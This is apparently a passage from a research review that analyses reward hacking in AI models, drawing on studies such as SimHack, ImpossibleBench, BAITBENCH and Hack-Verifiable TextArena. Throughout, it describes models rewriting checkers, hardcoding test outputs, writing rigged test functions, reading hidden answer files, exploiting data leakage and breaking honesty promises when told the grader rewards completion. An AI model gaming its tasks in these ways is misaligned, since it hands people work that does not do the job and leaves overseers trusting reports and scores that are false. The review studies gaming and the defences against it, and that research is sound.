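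The models also cheated on tasks outside the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For Qwen3-8B, this share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after both stages. On the puzzle, the fine-tuned models mostly cheated by rewriting the checker, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs into their code. A formula that treats each prompt separately cannot predict this transfer.

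### An exploit must first be sampled

The idealized equations average over all possible attempts, but a real model learns only from the attempts it makes. Each of Khalifa and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs sampled at most about 160,000 attempts. If a model produces an exploit once in a million attempts, the exploit has at most a 15% chance of appearing in such a run.

Suppose an exploit appears once in 10,000 attempts and each training step samples 256. The exploit then turns up in about 2.5% of steps, so it first appears after about 40 steps on average. The wait varies widely by chance. In about one run in ten, the exploit appears within four steps, and in about one in ten it still hasn't appeared after 90. With 1,024 attempts per step, the average wait falls to about 10 steps.

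The runs that Deng and colleagues collected for SimHack can be compared with this calculation. In most of the 325 runs, the model was given programming problems and told that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but it was not shown the function. The model could therefore write its own, and the grader accepted a solution that passed it. The onset of gaming is the point at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Some of the attempts counted as hacks solve the problem but also contain a rigged test function, so half the programs are not necessarily wrong at onset.

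Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 tended to make gaming start earlier. This fits the calculation above, in which a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

Sampling also helps explain the earlier finding that a model's initial rate of gaming does not determine the onset. The onset varied considerably by chance alone. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset in five runs of a training recipe to predict the median in five more runs of the same recipe, they were off by an average of 23.5%.

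Gaming began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other problem orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the exploits.

GRPO's scoring rule, which measures each attempt against the rest of its group, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that one of 16 attempts at a problem is an exploit that earns full marks:

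| The other 15 attempts | Training signal for the exploit |
|---|---|
| All fail | 3.9 |
| 12 honest passes, 3 failures | 0.5 |
| All honest passes | 0 |

Training reinforces the exploit eight times as strongly when every other attempt fails as when most of them pass, because it compares each attempt with the average of a small sample. An exploit that a model first finds on a hard problem can therefore spread quickly. Because the network's parameters are shared across problems, the exploit can also spread to problems that the model would otherwise have solved.

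SimHack is a simulator that includes both processes. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of correct, gamed and other answers. It samples attempts at random and uses them to update the probabilities for all problems. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to choose four problem orders for a 4-billion-parameter model. In real training, the onset of gaming came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

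The tilted policy does not depend on the order of the tasks, so a better order may postpone gaming rather than prevent it. A delay is still useful if developers stop training in time.

More training steps do not always bring more gaming, either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended coding runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps and found nearly identical rates of gaming. Tilting predicts such a plateau when training includes a KL penalty, as it did here. A plateau can also occur when all attempts at a problem earn the same score, because GRPO then has nothing to reinforce.

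### More reasoning before an answer

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much their models could reason, without training them further. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, "low" effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and "high" effort meant 16,000. For the OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the developers' settings.

All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, and the increase was largest for OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three of the six, so the evidence from any single model may be weak. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, the chance of all six gaming more at high effort would be 1 in 64. The combined evidence is weaker than that because the models are not fully independent: some come from the same developer, and all faced the same settings.

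Comparing only low and high reasoning effort can mislead. The two Claude models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but with no reasoning they gamed at least as much as at high effort.

More reasoning also had different effects in different settings, and it reduced gaming in at least one setting for each model. In the sales task, the Claude models gamed less with more reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 gamed more.

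If reasoning works as a search, it should increase gaming while it mainly finds exploits and reduce gaming once it finds honest solutions that score higher, as in the best-of-n example with a few excellent compilers. Finding better honest solutions cannot explain the fall in gaming in the sales task, because no set of valid sales reaches the quota. The Claude models may have become more reluctant to record an invalid sale, or better at noticing that a sale was invalid. In the theory's terms, reasoning can change the cost of gaming as well as the options that the agent finds. The conditions for a steady rise in gaming require each option's cost to stay fixed, so they do not guarantee that more reasoning leads to more gaming.

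### Remembering an earlier exploit

An agent can also discover an exploit in one task and use it in the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a mock file system with planted shortcuts to a collection of text games. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with full memory of the earlier games. The models could find each game's secret word in a file, and opening that file counted as a hack.

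Two of the five models never opened it in this experiment. The other three, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 series of ten games. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". The three models often played several games before their first hack, but after that they hacked in nearly every game.

A simpler explanation is that the model learns where to find the answer during its first hack. In the theory, finding the file takes effort only once, and reading it again takes almost none. Hacks in successive games are then complements, since the first makes the later ones easier.

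The late start of hacking, followed by steady repetition, suggests that something changed during play. Hacks would also cluster if some series were more prone to hacking from the start, but if this were the whole explanation, hacking in those series should usually have begun in the first game. The first hack may not have been an attempt to cheat, since Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, but curiosity does not explain repeated use as easily.

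Gaming rose because the models had learned more about their surroundings, while their parameters and the reward for winning stayed the same between games. A test in which an agent starts each task afresh could therefore underestimate how much it would game over a long deployment.

### Planning further ahead

Some exploits need several steps, and an agent has a reason to take the first step only if it gets credit for later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives an action credit for later rewards, with a method, also called MONA, that gives it credit only for its immediate reward. To keep the agent useful on longer tasks, the method can also reward actions that an overseer expects to help later.

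In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model earned a higher measured reward than under MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

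Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far ahead rewards counted during training. Easy tests in the first step make poor code in the second more rewarding, but an agent gains nothing from writing easy tests if it gets no credit for the second step.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the planning horizon more finely in a small grid world. An agent earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The designers want the agent to push in one block. The agent can push in both blocks and earn two points if it first places one in front of the camera. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

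Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon generally makes a system more powerful and gives it more potential for multi-step exploits, but they caution that this is "not strictly true".

The pattern can fail. Suppose an agent must commit at the start to either an exploit that earns 1, 0 and 5 points over three steps or honest work that earns 0, 2 and 0.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Exploit's points within that horizon | Honest work's points within that horizon | Plan chosen | Total points earned |
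|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Exploit | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Honest work | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | Exploit | 6 |

As the horizon grows, both gaming and the total reward fall and then rise again. This is consistent with the proof that the proxy score cannot fall as pressure increases, because the proof applies to agents that maximize the same score under different pressures, and changing the horizon changes the score that the agent maximizes.

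## Does raising the reward or the stakes lead to more gaming?

Developers can raise the stakes for an agent in several ways. They can multiply all rewards and penalties by the same number, multiply only the rewards, or give one part of the score more weight. They can also tell the agent that more is at stake without changing the reward. Only some of these changes increase optimization pressure, and we should expect only some to affect gaming.

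### Multiplying the reward

If an agent always picks its best option, multiplying every gain and cost by the same positive number does not change its choice, because the options keep the same ranking. Multiplying only the gains is the same as raising β.

In the compiler example, the agent uses the lookup table when 0.44β > F, where F is the net deterrent to cheating. If β is 0.1 and F is 0.22, the agent works honestly. It still does if the developers multiply both the score and the deterrent by ten. If they multiply only the score by ten, the left side rises to 0.44 and the agent cheats. Some deterrents, such as effort or a reluctance left over from earlier training, don't grow when developers enlarge a reward. So even if developers raise a fine in proportion to the reward, β can still rise relative to those other deterrents.

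The scale of rewards can also affect gaming while a model is still learning, even if there are no costs. Under gradient ascent, doubling every reward doubles each update, which has the same effect as training for twice as long. In the earlier example where failing scores 0, honest work 0.8 and gaming 1, doubling the rewards would raise the rate of gaming at a training time of 5 from 6% to 16%, the rate the model would otherwise reach at a time of 10. Adam, a widely used optimizer, removes most of this effect because it divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients.

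### Training methods that cancel the scale

GRPO removes the scale from the rewards themselves, because it divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage. Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same:

| Rewards for four answers | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
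|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 4.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The cancellation is not quite exact because, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, the formula includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero when all the answers get the same score. The constant makes little difference unless the spread of rewards is about as small as the constant.

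A larger reward does not outweigh GRPO's KL penalty either. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard implementation puts the penalty in the training loss, so it is not divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Developers who want to raise β must lower the penalty's weight instead. With PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, developers commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so multiplying the reward by ten before the subtraction makes the penalty relatively weaker.

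The division can also cancel a penalty for gaming. Suppose one answer in a group of four is an exploit that earns 1 point, the other three fail and earn nothing, and a monitor deducts 0.2 points from the exploit. Its reward falls to 0.8, but its advantage is still 1.73, as it would be with a deduction of 0.9. A deduction of 1.1 would put the exploit below the failures and change its advantage to −1.73. When every other attempt fails, a penalty smaller than the exploit's reward therefore has no effect on its advantage. Such a penalty does have an effect if the group also contains an honest pass worth 1 point and only two failures. A deduction of 0.2 then lowers the exploit's advantage from 1 to 0.77 and raises the honest answer's from 1 to 1.21.

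Dividing by the standard deviation also affects some prompts more than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. This is partly why a lone exploit among 15 failures gets such a strong training signal. Its advantage is 3.9 times that of a pass on a problem where half of the 16 attempts pass. Without the division, it would be 1.9 times as large.

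### Giving one part of the score more weight

Many rewards are weighted sums of several components, such as tests passed and readability. The adding-up proof applies to each component if we treat it as the proxy score and everything else as part of the cost, so raising a component's weight cannot lower the amount of it that an ideal agent earns. Gaming may rise or fall, depending on whether the exploit or honest work earns more of that component.

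Suppose a reviewer scores the two compilers for readability and gives the honest attempt 0.6 and the lookup table 0. If we ignore costs, the agent's reward is the visible pass rate plus the reviewer's score.

| Weight on tests | Weight on review | Honest compiler | Lookup table | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.97 | Honest compiler |
| 2 | 1 | 1.66 | 1.94 | Lookup table |
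| 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.97 | Honest compiler |

Both changes increase the reward, but only extra weight on the tests leads to cheating. The opposite would be true if the reviewer were easier to fool than the tests.

A similar rule holds for the tilted policy. As the weight on a component rises, the rate of gaming changes by β times the covariance between gaming and that component. Gaming therefore becomes more common if, for the same prompt, gamed outputs score above the policy's current average on that component.

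Raising the reward for honest work can also change how much gaming occurs. In the quadratic example with k = 0.5, a = 3 and β = 0.2, raising that reward from 4 points to 5 lowers gaming from 0.67 to 0.53, because the two activities are substitutes. If they were complements, with k = −0.5, the same raise would increase gaming from 1.73 to 1.87.

Adding a reward component that the agent can earn without doing the task is risky even when the component is small. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave reinforcement-learning agents a "satiation" signal, a reward for keeping an internal level topped up, whose total return was provably capped. In both tasks tested, agents trained with PPO learned to collect this reward directly, neglected the task, and did worse than agents without the signal. A modest penalty for resetting the level restored performance on the task. The cap did not prevent gaming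 because even a small reward can give the agent a higher return than its alternatives when collecting it carries no penalty.

### When higher stakes make a score less informative

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what happens when the people who use a score know that others manipulate it. Agents in its model differ in two ways. Each has a natural action, η, which is what the agent would do if nobody were judging. For a student, this might be the test score they would get without special preparation. Each agent also has a gaming ability, γ, which determines how easily they can raise their action above η. Observers see only the final action, x, and want to estimate η.

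In their leading example, which Frankel and Kartik (2020) restate in slides for a later paper, an agent maximizes

s × (observers' estimate of η) − (x − η)²/γ,

where s is the stakes. If observers raise their estimate by b for each extra point of x, the agent's best choice is

x = η + ½sbγ.

Gaming, the difference between x and η, therefore grows with the stakes, with the agent's ability and with the observers' trust in the score. But observers know this and trust the score less when the stakes are high. If η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the best linear estimate has

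b = 1/(1 + ¼s²b²).

In this example, b is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from natural actions rather than from gaming ability.

| Stakes (s) | Observers' trust in the score (b) | Gaming per unit of ability | Gaming if b stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 10 |

Raising the stakes from 4 to 20 doubles gaming instead of multiplying it by five, because the score influences observers less. The higher stakes also reduce the share of the variation that reflects natural actions from 50% to 20%. Frankel and Kartik prove under more general conditions that observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions when the stakes are higher.

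The loss of information depends on agents having different gaming abilities. If they were all equally good at gaming, they would inflate their scores by the same amount, and observers could subtract it. An automatic grader with a fixed formula is closer to the table's last column, since it gives a point the same credit however much gaming the stakes encourage.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), asks how much someone who can commit to a rule should rely on the score. It finds that the best rule is less sensitive to the score than the one observers would settle on by repeatedly adjusting to the data. At s = 4, lowering b from 0.50 to about 0.42 reduces gaming by 16% and the average squared error by 8%. The commitment is hard to keep, because once agents game less, the score becomes more reliable and the best estimate from the new data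 would use b = 0.59.

Both papers treat the extra action as gaming that produces nothing of value, but exam preparation may teach something useful. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with richer students preparing more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. Preparation may have built useful skills, or some students may not have tried hard on the low-stakes test. In either case, higher stakes can improve a measure when they also bring out effort that matters to the people using it.

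### Threats and promises in the prompt

Changing what an agent reads about the stakes is much easier than retraining it. Roth and colleagues tested whether such changes affect gaming in Hack-Verifiable TextArena, their collection of text games. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. In each game they could read the answer in a hidden file or exploit a bug in the game's code.

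At the lowest stress level, the researchers asked the model to win. At the next level, they promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing or making mistakes. At the highest level, they added that another model would replace it if it lost or was too slow. Raising the stress level had a marginal effect on gaming, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gamed less under higher stress. Roth and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not explain it.

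The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each model played 30 games at each stress level. At a gaming rate near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 25 percentage points between two levels for a single model, or 11 points for all five together. Besides raising the stakes, the stressful prompts included a request for quick wins in few turns, which might encourage shortcuts, and a threat of punishment for mistakes, which might encourage caution.

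Instructions about the rules had a clearer effect. All five models gamed less when the researchers told them to follow the rules, and even less when the researchers explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour, although some gaming remained. In the theory's terms, such an instruction makes gaming less attractive without making a win more valuable. It may also clear up ambiguity about whether the model is allowed to read other files.

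### Asking agents for valid results

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect on data-analysis tasks. The researchers gave seven frontier agents tables of synthetic data and asked them to make the best predictions they could, scored on a public test set. A hidden test set without the shortcuts planted in the tasks showed whether an improvement was real.

In one task, rows from the same user or device appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up the typical value for that user or device. In another, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows with the same answers. In both tasks, an agent could make a fair prediction without these shortcuts. In the remaining task, the labels were coin flips, so the honest response was to report that there was nothing to learn.

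Two language models judged the runs and classified 57.1% as reward hacking on average. The rate was 82.5% for repeated entities, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Without the coin-flip task, the average was 77.5%.

The 57.1% figure combines two versions of the prompt. The rate was 60.2% with the ordinary prompt. In the other version, Prasad and colleagues told agents not to count an improvement as a success if it depended on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or a similar shortcut. That reduced the rate by 6.2 points, to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, as its rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, but the change was not statistically significant.

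The warning often changed how an agent described its work more than it changed the work itself. Prasad and colleagues compared runs on the same data with and without the warning. In pairs where the agent gamed the task both times, the share of runs in which it explicitly questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it. Looking up an entity's past values is a standard technique in data analysis, so some agents may not have regarded it as cheating, even though the warning mentioned entity overlap.

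More specific prohibitions may work better. In preliminary experiments, Prasad and colleagues asked a Claude agent to improve a small language model's benchmark score. The agent cheated in four of five runs without rules against particular cheats, such as training on the test data, and in none of the four runs with such rules. The runs differed in length and in the model being improved, so this evidence is only suggestive.

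The stakes were also raised in preliminary runs of another research task, where agents were told that a funding demonstration depended on strong results. None clearly cheated. But the agents had not cheated without the pressure either, and there were few runs, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of higher stakes on tasks where agents already cheat.

### Why stated stakes differ from rewards in training

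A training reward changes a model's parameters whether or not the model knows about it, while a reward promised in a prompt changes only the text the model reads. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, no matter how someone describes it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would tend to learn that behaviour, and pursued if the learner does it. In the text games, reading the answer file helped a model win at every stress level, so the incentive to cheat was always present. The threats did not strengthen it, because nobody replaced a model that lost.

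A threat can still influence a model because the model has learned from similar language, but the effect won't necessarily be like that of raising β. In human writing, people under pressure sometimes cut corners and sometimes take extra care. Even a model that took the threat literally might expect both a larger reward for winning and a larger punishment for getting caught, which could leave its best choice unchanged.

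Training can make models more sensitive to information about rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers trained each version on made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often the model broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a coding task. The late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents, and the gap between the two rates was smaller. This suggests that the model came to depend on its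 beliefs about the grader during reinforcement learning, although the comparison covers only one training run.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained models in a synthetic environment called MoneyWorld while showing them a payoff, much as a company might show an agent its profits or performance targets. The models learned to put the displayed payoff ahead of the real task, including in areas outside their training. When the researchers changed which action the display rewarded, the models switched to that action. Models that never saw the payoff during training did not learn to put it ahead of the task.

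The habit also overrode safe behaviour. Che and Wu trained a model only on harmless money tasks, then gave it decisions in which it had previously always chosen the safe action. It abandoned that action whenever the display showed a reward for an unsafe one, and returned to it when they hid the display. They found the same pattern in models of several sizes and families, but in an artificial setting designed to isolate this effect.

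These models responded to information about which behaviour is rewarded, which is different from responding to the size of the reward. A model that has learned to take the action with the highest displayed reward would take the same action if every reward were ten times larger.

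## Do more capable agents game more?

A more capable agent may find exploits that a weaker one would miss, or carry out familiar exploits with less effort, both of which favour gaming. It may also do the intended work with less effort, which usually reduces gaming.

When an agent that picks its best option gains new options, it either keeps its old choice or switches to a new one. If all the new options are exploits, an honest agent may start gaming, but a gaming agent will not stop. If they are all honest solutions, a gaming agent may stop gaming, and an honest agent will stay honest. An agent that becomes more capable usually gains both kinds of options at once.

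In the quadratic example, gaming rises with pressure if its return, a, exceeds kc, where c is the return to honest work and k measures how strongly the two interfere. Now suppose that pressure stays fixed while capability changes a by Δa and c by Δc. Gaming then changes by

β(Δa − kΔc)/(1 − k²).

It rises only if Δa exceeds kΔc. An agent can therefore game more under greater pressure and still game less as it becomes more capable. The table uses k = 0.5, β = 0.2 and h₀ = 0.3, as before.

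| Agent | a | c | Gaming | Honest work | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 3.87 |
| Improved mainly at honest work | 3.5 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 7.47 |
| Improved mainly at exploits | 5 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 7.17 |
| Twice as good at both | 6 | 8 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 14.67 |

All three improved agents are better at exploits than the original, but the one that improved mainly at honest work games less. Doubling both returns has the same effect as doubling β, so improving gaming and honest work in the same proportion has the same effect as increasing optimization pressure.

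The formula also predicts the effect of changing only one return. Making the exploit harder (lowering a) always reduces gaming. Making the task harder (lowering c) increases gaming if the two activities are substitutes and has no effect if they are independent.

### Harder tasks and harder exploits

Roth and colleagues made three games in Hack-Verifiable TextArena harder while keeping the planted shortcuts the same. They cut Wordle from six guesses to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled the sliding-tile puzzle more. Gaming rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and three games. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the source code and noticed that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to use this bug, but then found the answer in a file.

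Each model played only ten games at each level of each game, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single model's curve. Longer games might give a model more chances to explore its environment. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves with seven disks, compared with seven with three disks. But Wordle gets shorter as it gets harder, so length would not explain a rise in gaming there. The simplest explanation is that gaming and honest play are substitutes, since a player who has read the answer gains nothing from further deduction.

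Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the exploit by hiding the Wordle answer in six ways. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the model had to search a crowded set of folders and decrypt the file with a key stored elsewhere. Gaming fell steadily as the exploit got harder. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every game when the prompt gave its location, but never opened it once they had to look for it. Effort alone may not explain such a sharp drop, because listing the files in a folder takes a single command. A model might also take a prompt that points to a file as permission to open it.

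In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found the opposite relation with task difficulty. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a coding task when the original task was easier. This is consistent with the theory, because honest work earns nothing on an impossible task, so c stays at zero however hard the original was. A harder original can still lower a by making cheating harder, since, as Zhong and colleagues point out, the agent may still need time to understand the code.

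Difficulty may have had a similar effect on the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on their arithmetic puzzle. Cheats made up a smaller share of passing solutions on LeetCode programming problems than on the easier HumanEval ones. Khalifa and colleagues think the harder problems also made the exploit harder to carry out.

In BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues found that gaming fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. They expect this is because larger datasets make the real pattern easier to learn. Gaming did not follow this trend on the task with repeated users or devices, where looking up past values remained the easiest way to get a high score.

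In the coin-flip task, more data also weakens the exploit of trying many sets of predictions and keeping the one with the highest public score. The accuracy of random guesses has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 test rows, but 0.35 points with 20,000. The overall decline in gaming may therefore reflect both easier honest work and a less rewarding exploit.

Results from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, are even harder to separate into these effects. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and gamed more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, because the tasks were harder, or because the software connecting the model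 to its tools was different. The first two would both increase gaming, since a visible scoring function makes exploits easier and harder tasks make honest work less rewarding.

### Raising the cost of honest work

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark includes harder versions of its tasks with the same opportunities to cheat. Its four families of tasks, each with six steps, cover data pipelines, service logs, code performance and reconstructing scattered records. Agents use a command line and a Python interpreter, and a program checks their logs for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, editing the scoring code or forging an intermediate result. The grader assesses correctness separately, so a run can be both correct and gamed.

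In one task, an agent had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a metadata file that already contained the identifiers and copied them in two calls.

The hard versions take two to ten times as much work to solve honestly, with larger files, tighter limits and more hidden checks. The median honest success took 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. All thirteen models gamed more on the hard versions. But longer runs also give an agent more chances to cheat, so the last column of the table gives the amount of gaming we would expect if every tool call carried the same risk of an exploit at both difficulty levels.

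| Model | Gaming, standard | Gaming, hard | Expected from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For o1, o3 and R1-Zero, longer runs could explain the entire increase. GPT-4o and V3 gamed more than this estimate predicts, so harder tasks may have made them more likely to cheat at each step. The estimate is rough because the tool-call figures are medians across models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant on their own.

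Thaman interprets the pattern as a complexity threshold above which the training of production models no longer suppresses gaming. The results fit this interpretation for models that started with almost no gaming, but they cover only two levels of difficulty, so they cannot show whether gaming rises abruptly or gradually.

Thaman also joined steps into chains, in which each step needs the output of the one before. Gaming was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Agents can check their own work on the first four steps. If this is right, adding another step that agents can check would not cause a similar jump.

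The evidence on chains is limited because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65.

### Making exploits harder

Thaman also tested a hardened environment, which randomized intermediate outputs, verified each step, checked submissions more strictly and gave agents access to fewer files. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The stricter checks alone reduced gaming by 41.5%, and the restricted file access alone reduced it by 36.9%. Thaman describes the 6.5% as an average across all models and tasks, but the published rates for the thirteen models average 4.6%, so the two figures probably cover different runs.

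Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after. It could have fallen by as much as 5.7 points if every blocked exploit had turned a success into a failure. So at least some agents probably did the work honestly once they could no longer cheat, as o3 did when Thaman removed the metadata folder.

Hardening can also make honest work more difficult. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but performance on ordinary tasks fell too, because agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance. Agents could no longer cheat by editing tests, but they could still write code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

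### Comparisons across models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They gave the agents nine flawed proxies for the true reward. To vary capability, they changed the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

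In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged a car onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway moved faster, but the people in the stopped car never got anywhere. This sudden change resembles the threshold for an all-or-nothing exploit.

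Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of actions and the quality of observations. In the traffic simulation, more precise actions lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. The agents had no safety training, so comparing them isolates the effect of capability better than comparing commercial models does. But Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed proxies, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often capability leads to gaming.

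Comparisons of language models give mixed results. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since honest work scores zero on these tasks, greater capability should increase cheating unless developers have also made the model more reluctant to cheat.

By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that on SpecBench, where honest solutions exist, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Almost all models scored near the maximum on the visible tests, so greater capability mainly improved the hidden scores. More search did not shrink the gaps in the same way. The typical gap remained above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. This is further evidence that greater capability is not equivalent to more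 optimization pressure.

The gap also depended on task size. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. As the database example showed, though, a gap can occur without cheating.

Roth and colleagues measured gaming and honest win rates for twelve models in TextArena. The correlation between the two is 0.33 across the published averages, but it falls to 0.08 without one weak model, Gemma 4 31B. With all twelve models, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 0.76, so these averages do not establish a relationship in either direction.

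The honest win rate is also an imperfect measure of capability because it covers only games in which the model did not cheat. If models cheat mostly in games they would otherwise lose, the remaining games are easier, and a model that cheats a lot will look more capable than it is.

### The newest models

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge whether each of 3,810 passing runs had passed through deliberate exploitation. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed exploit rose steeply between model generations and then fell.

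| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise also occurred on tasks that the earlier models could pass. Of the 49 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, only Fable 5 had a confirmed exploit on 25, and only Opus 4.7 had one on a single task. Of the 104 tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, only GPT-5.6 Sol had a confirmed exploit on 70, and only GPT-5.1 had one on a single task. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could also have solved most of these tasks honestly, they cheated because it was easier or because they were more willing to.

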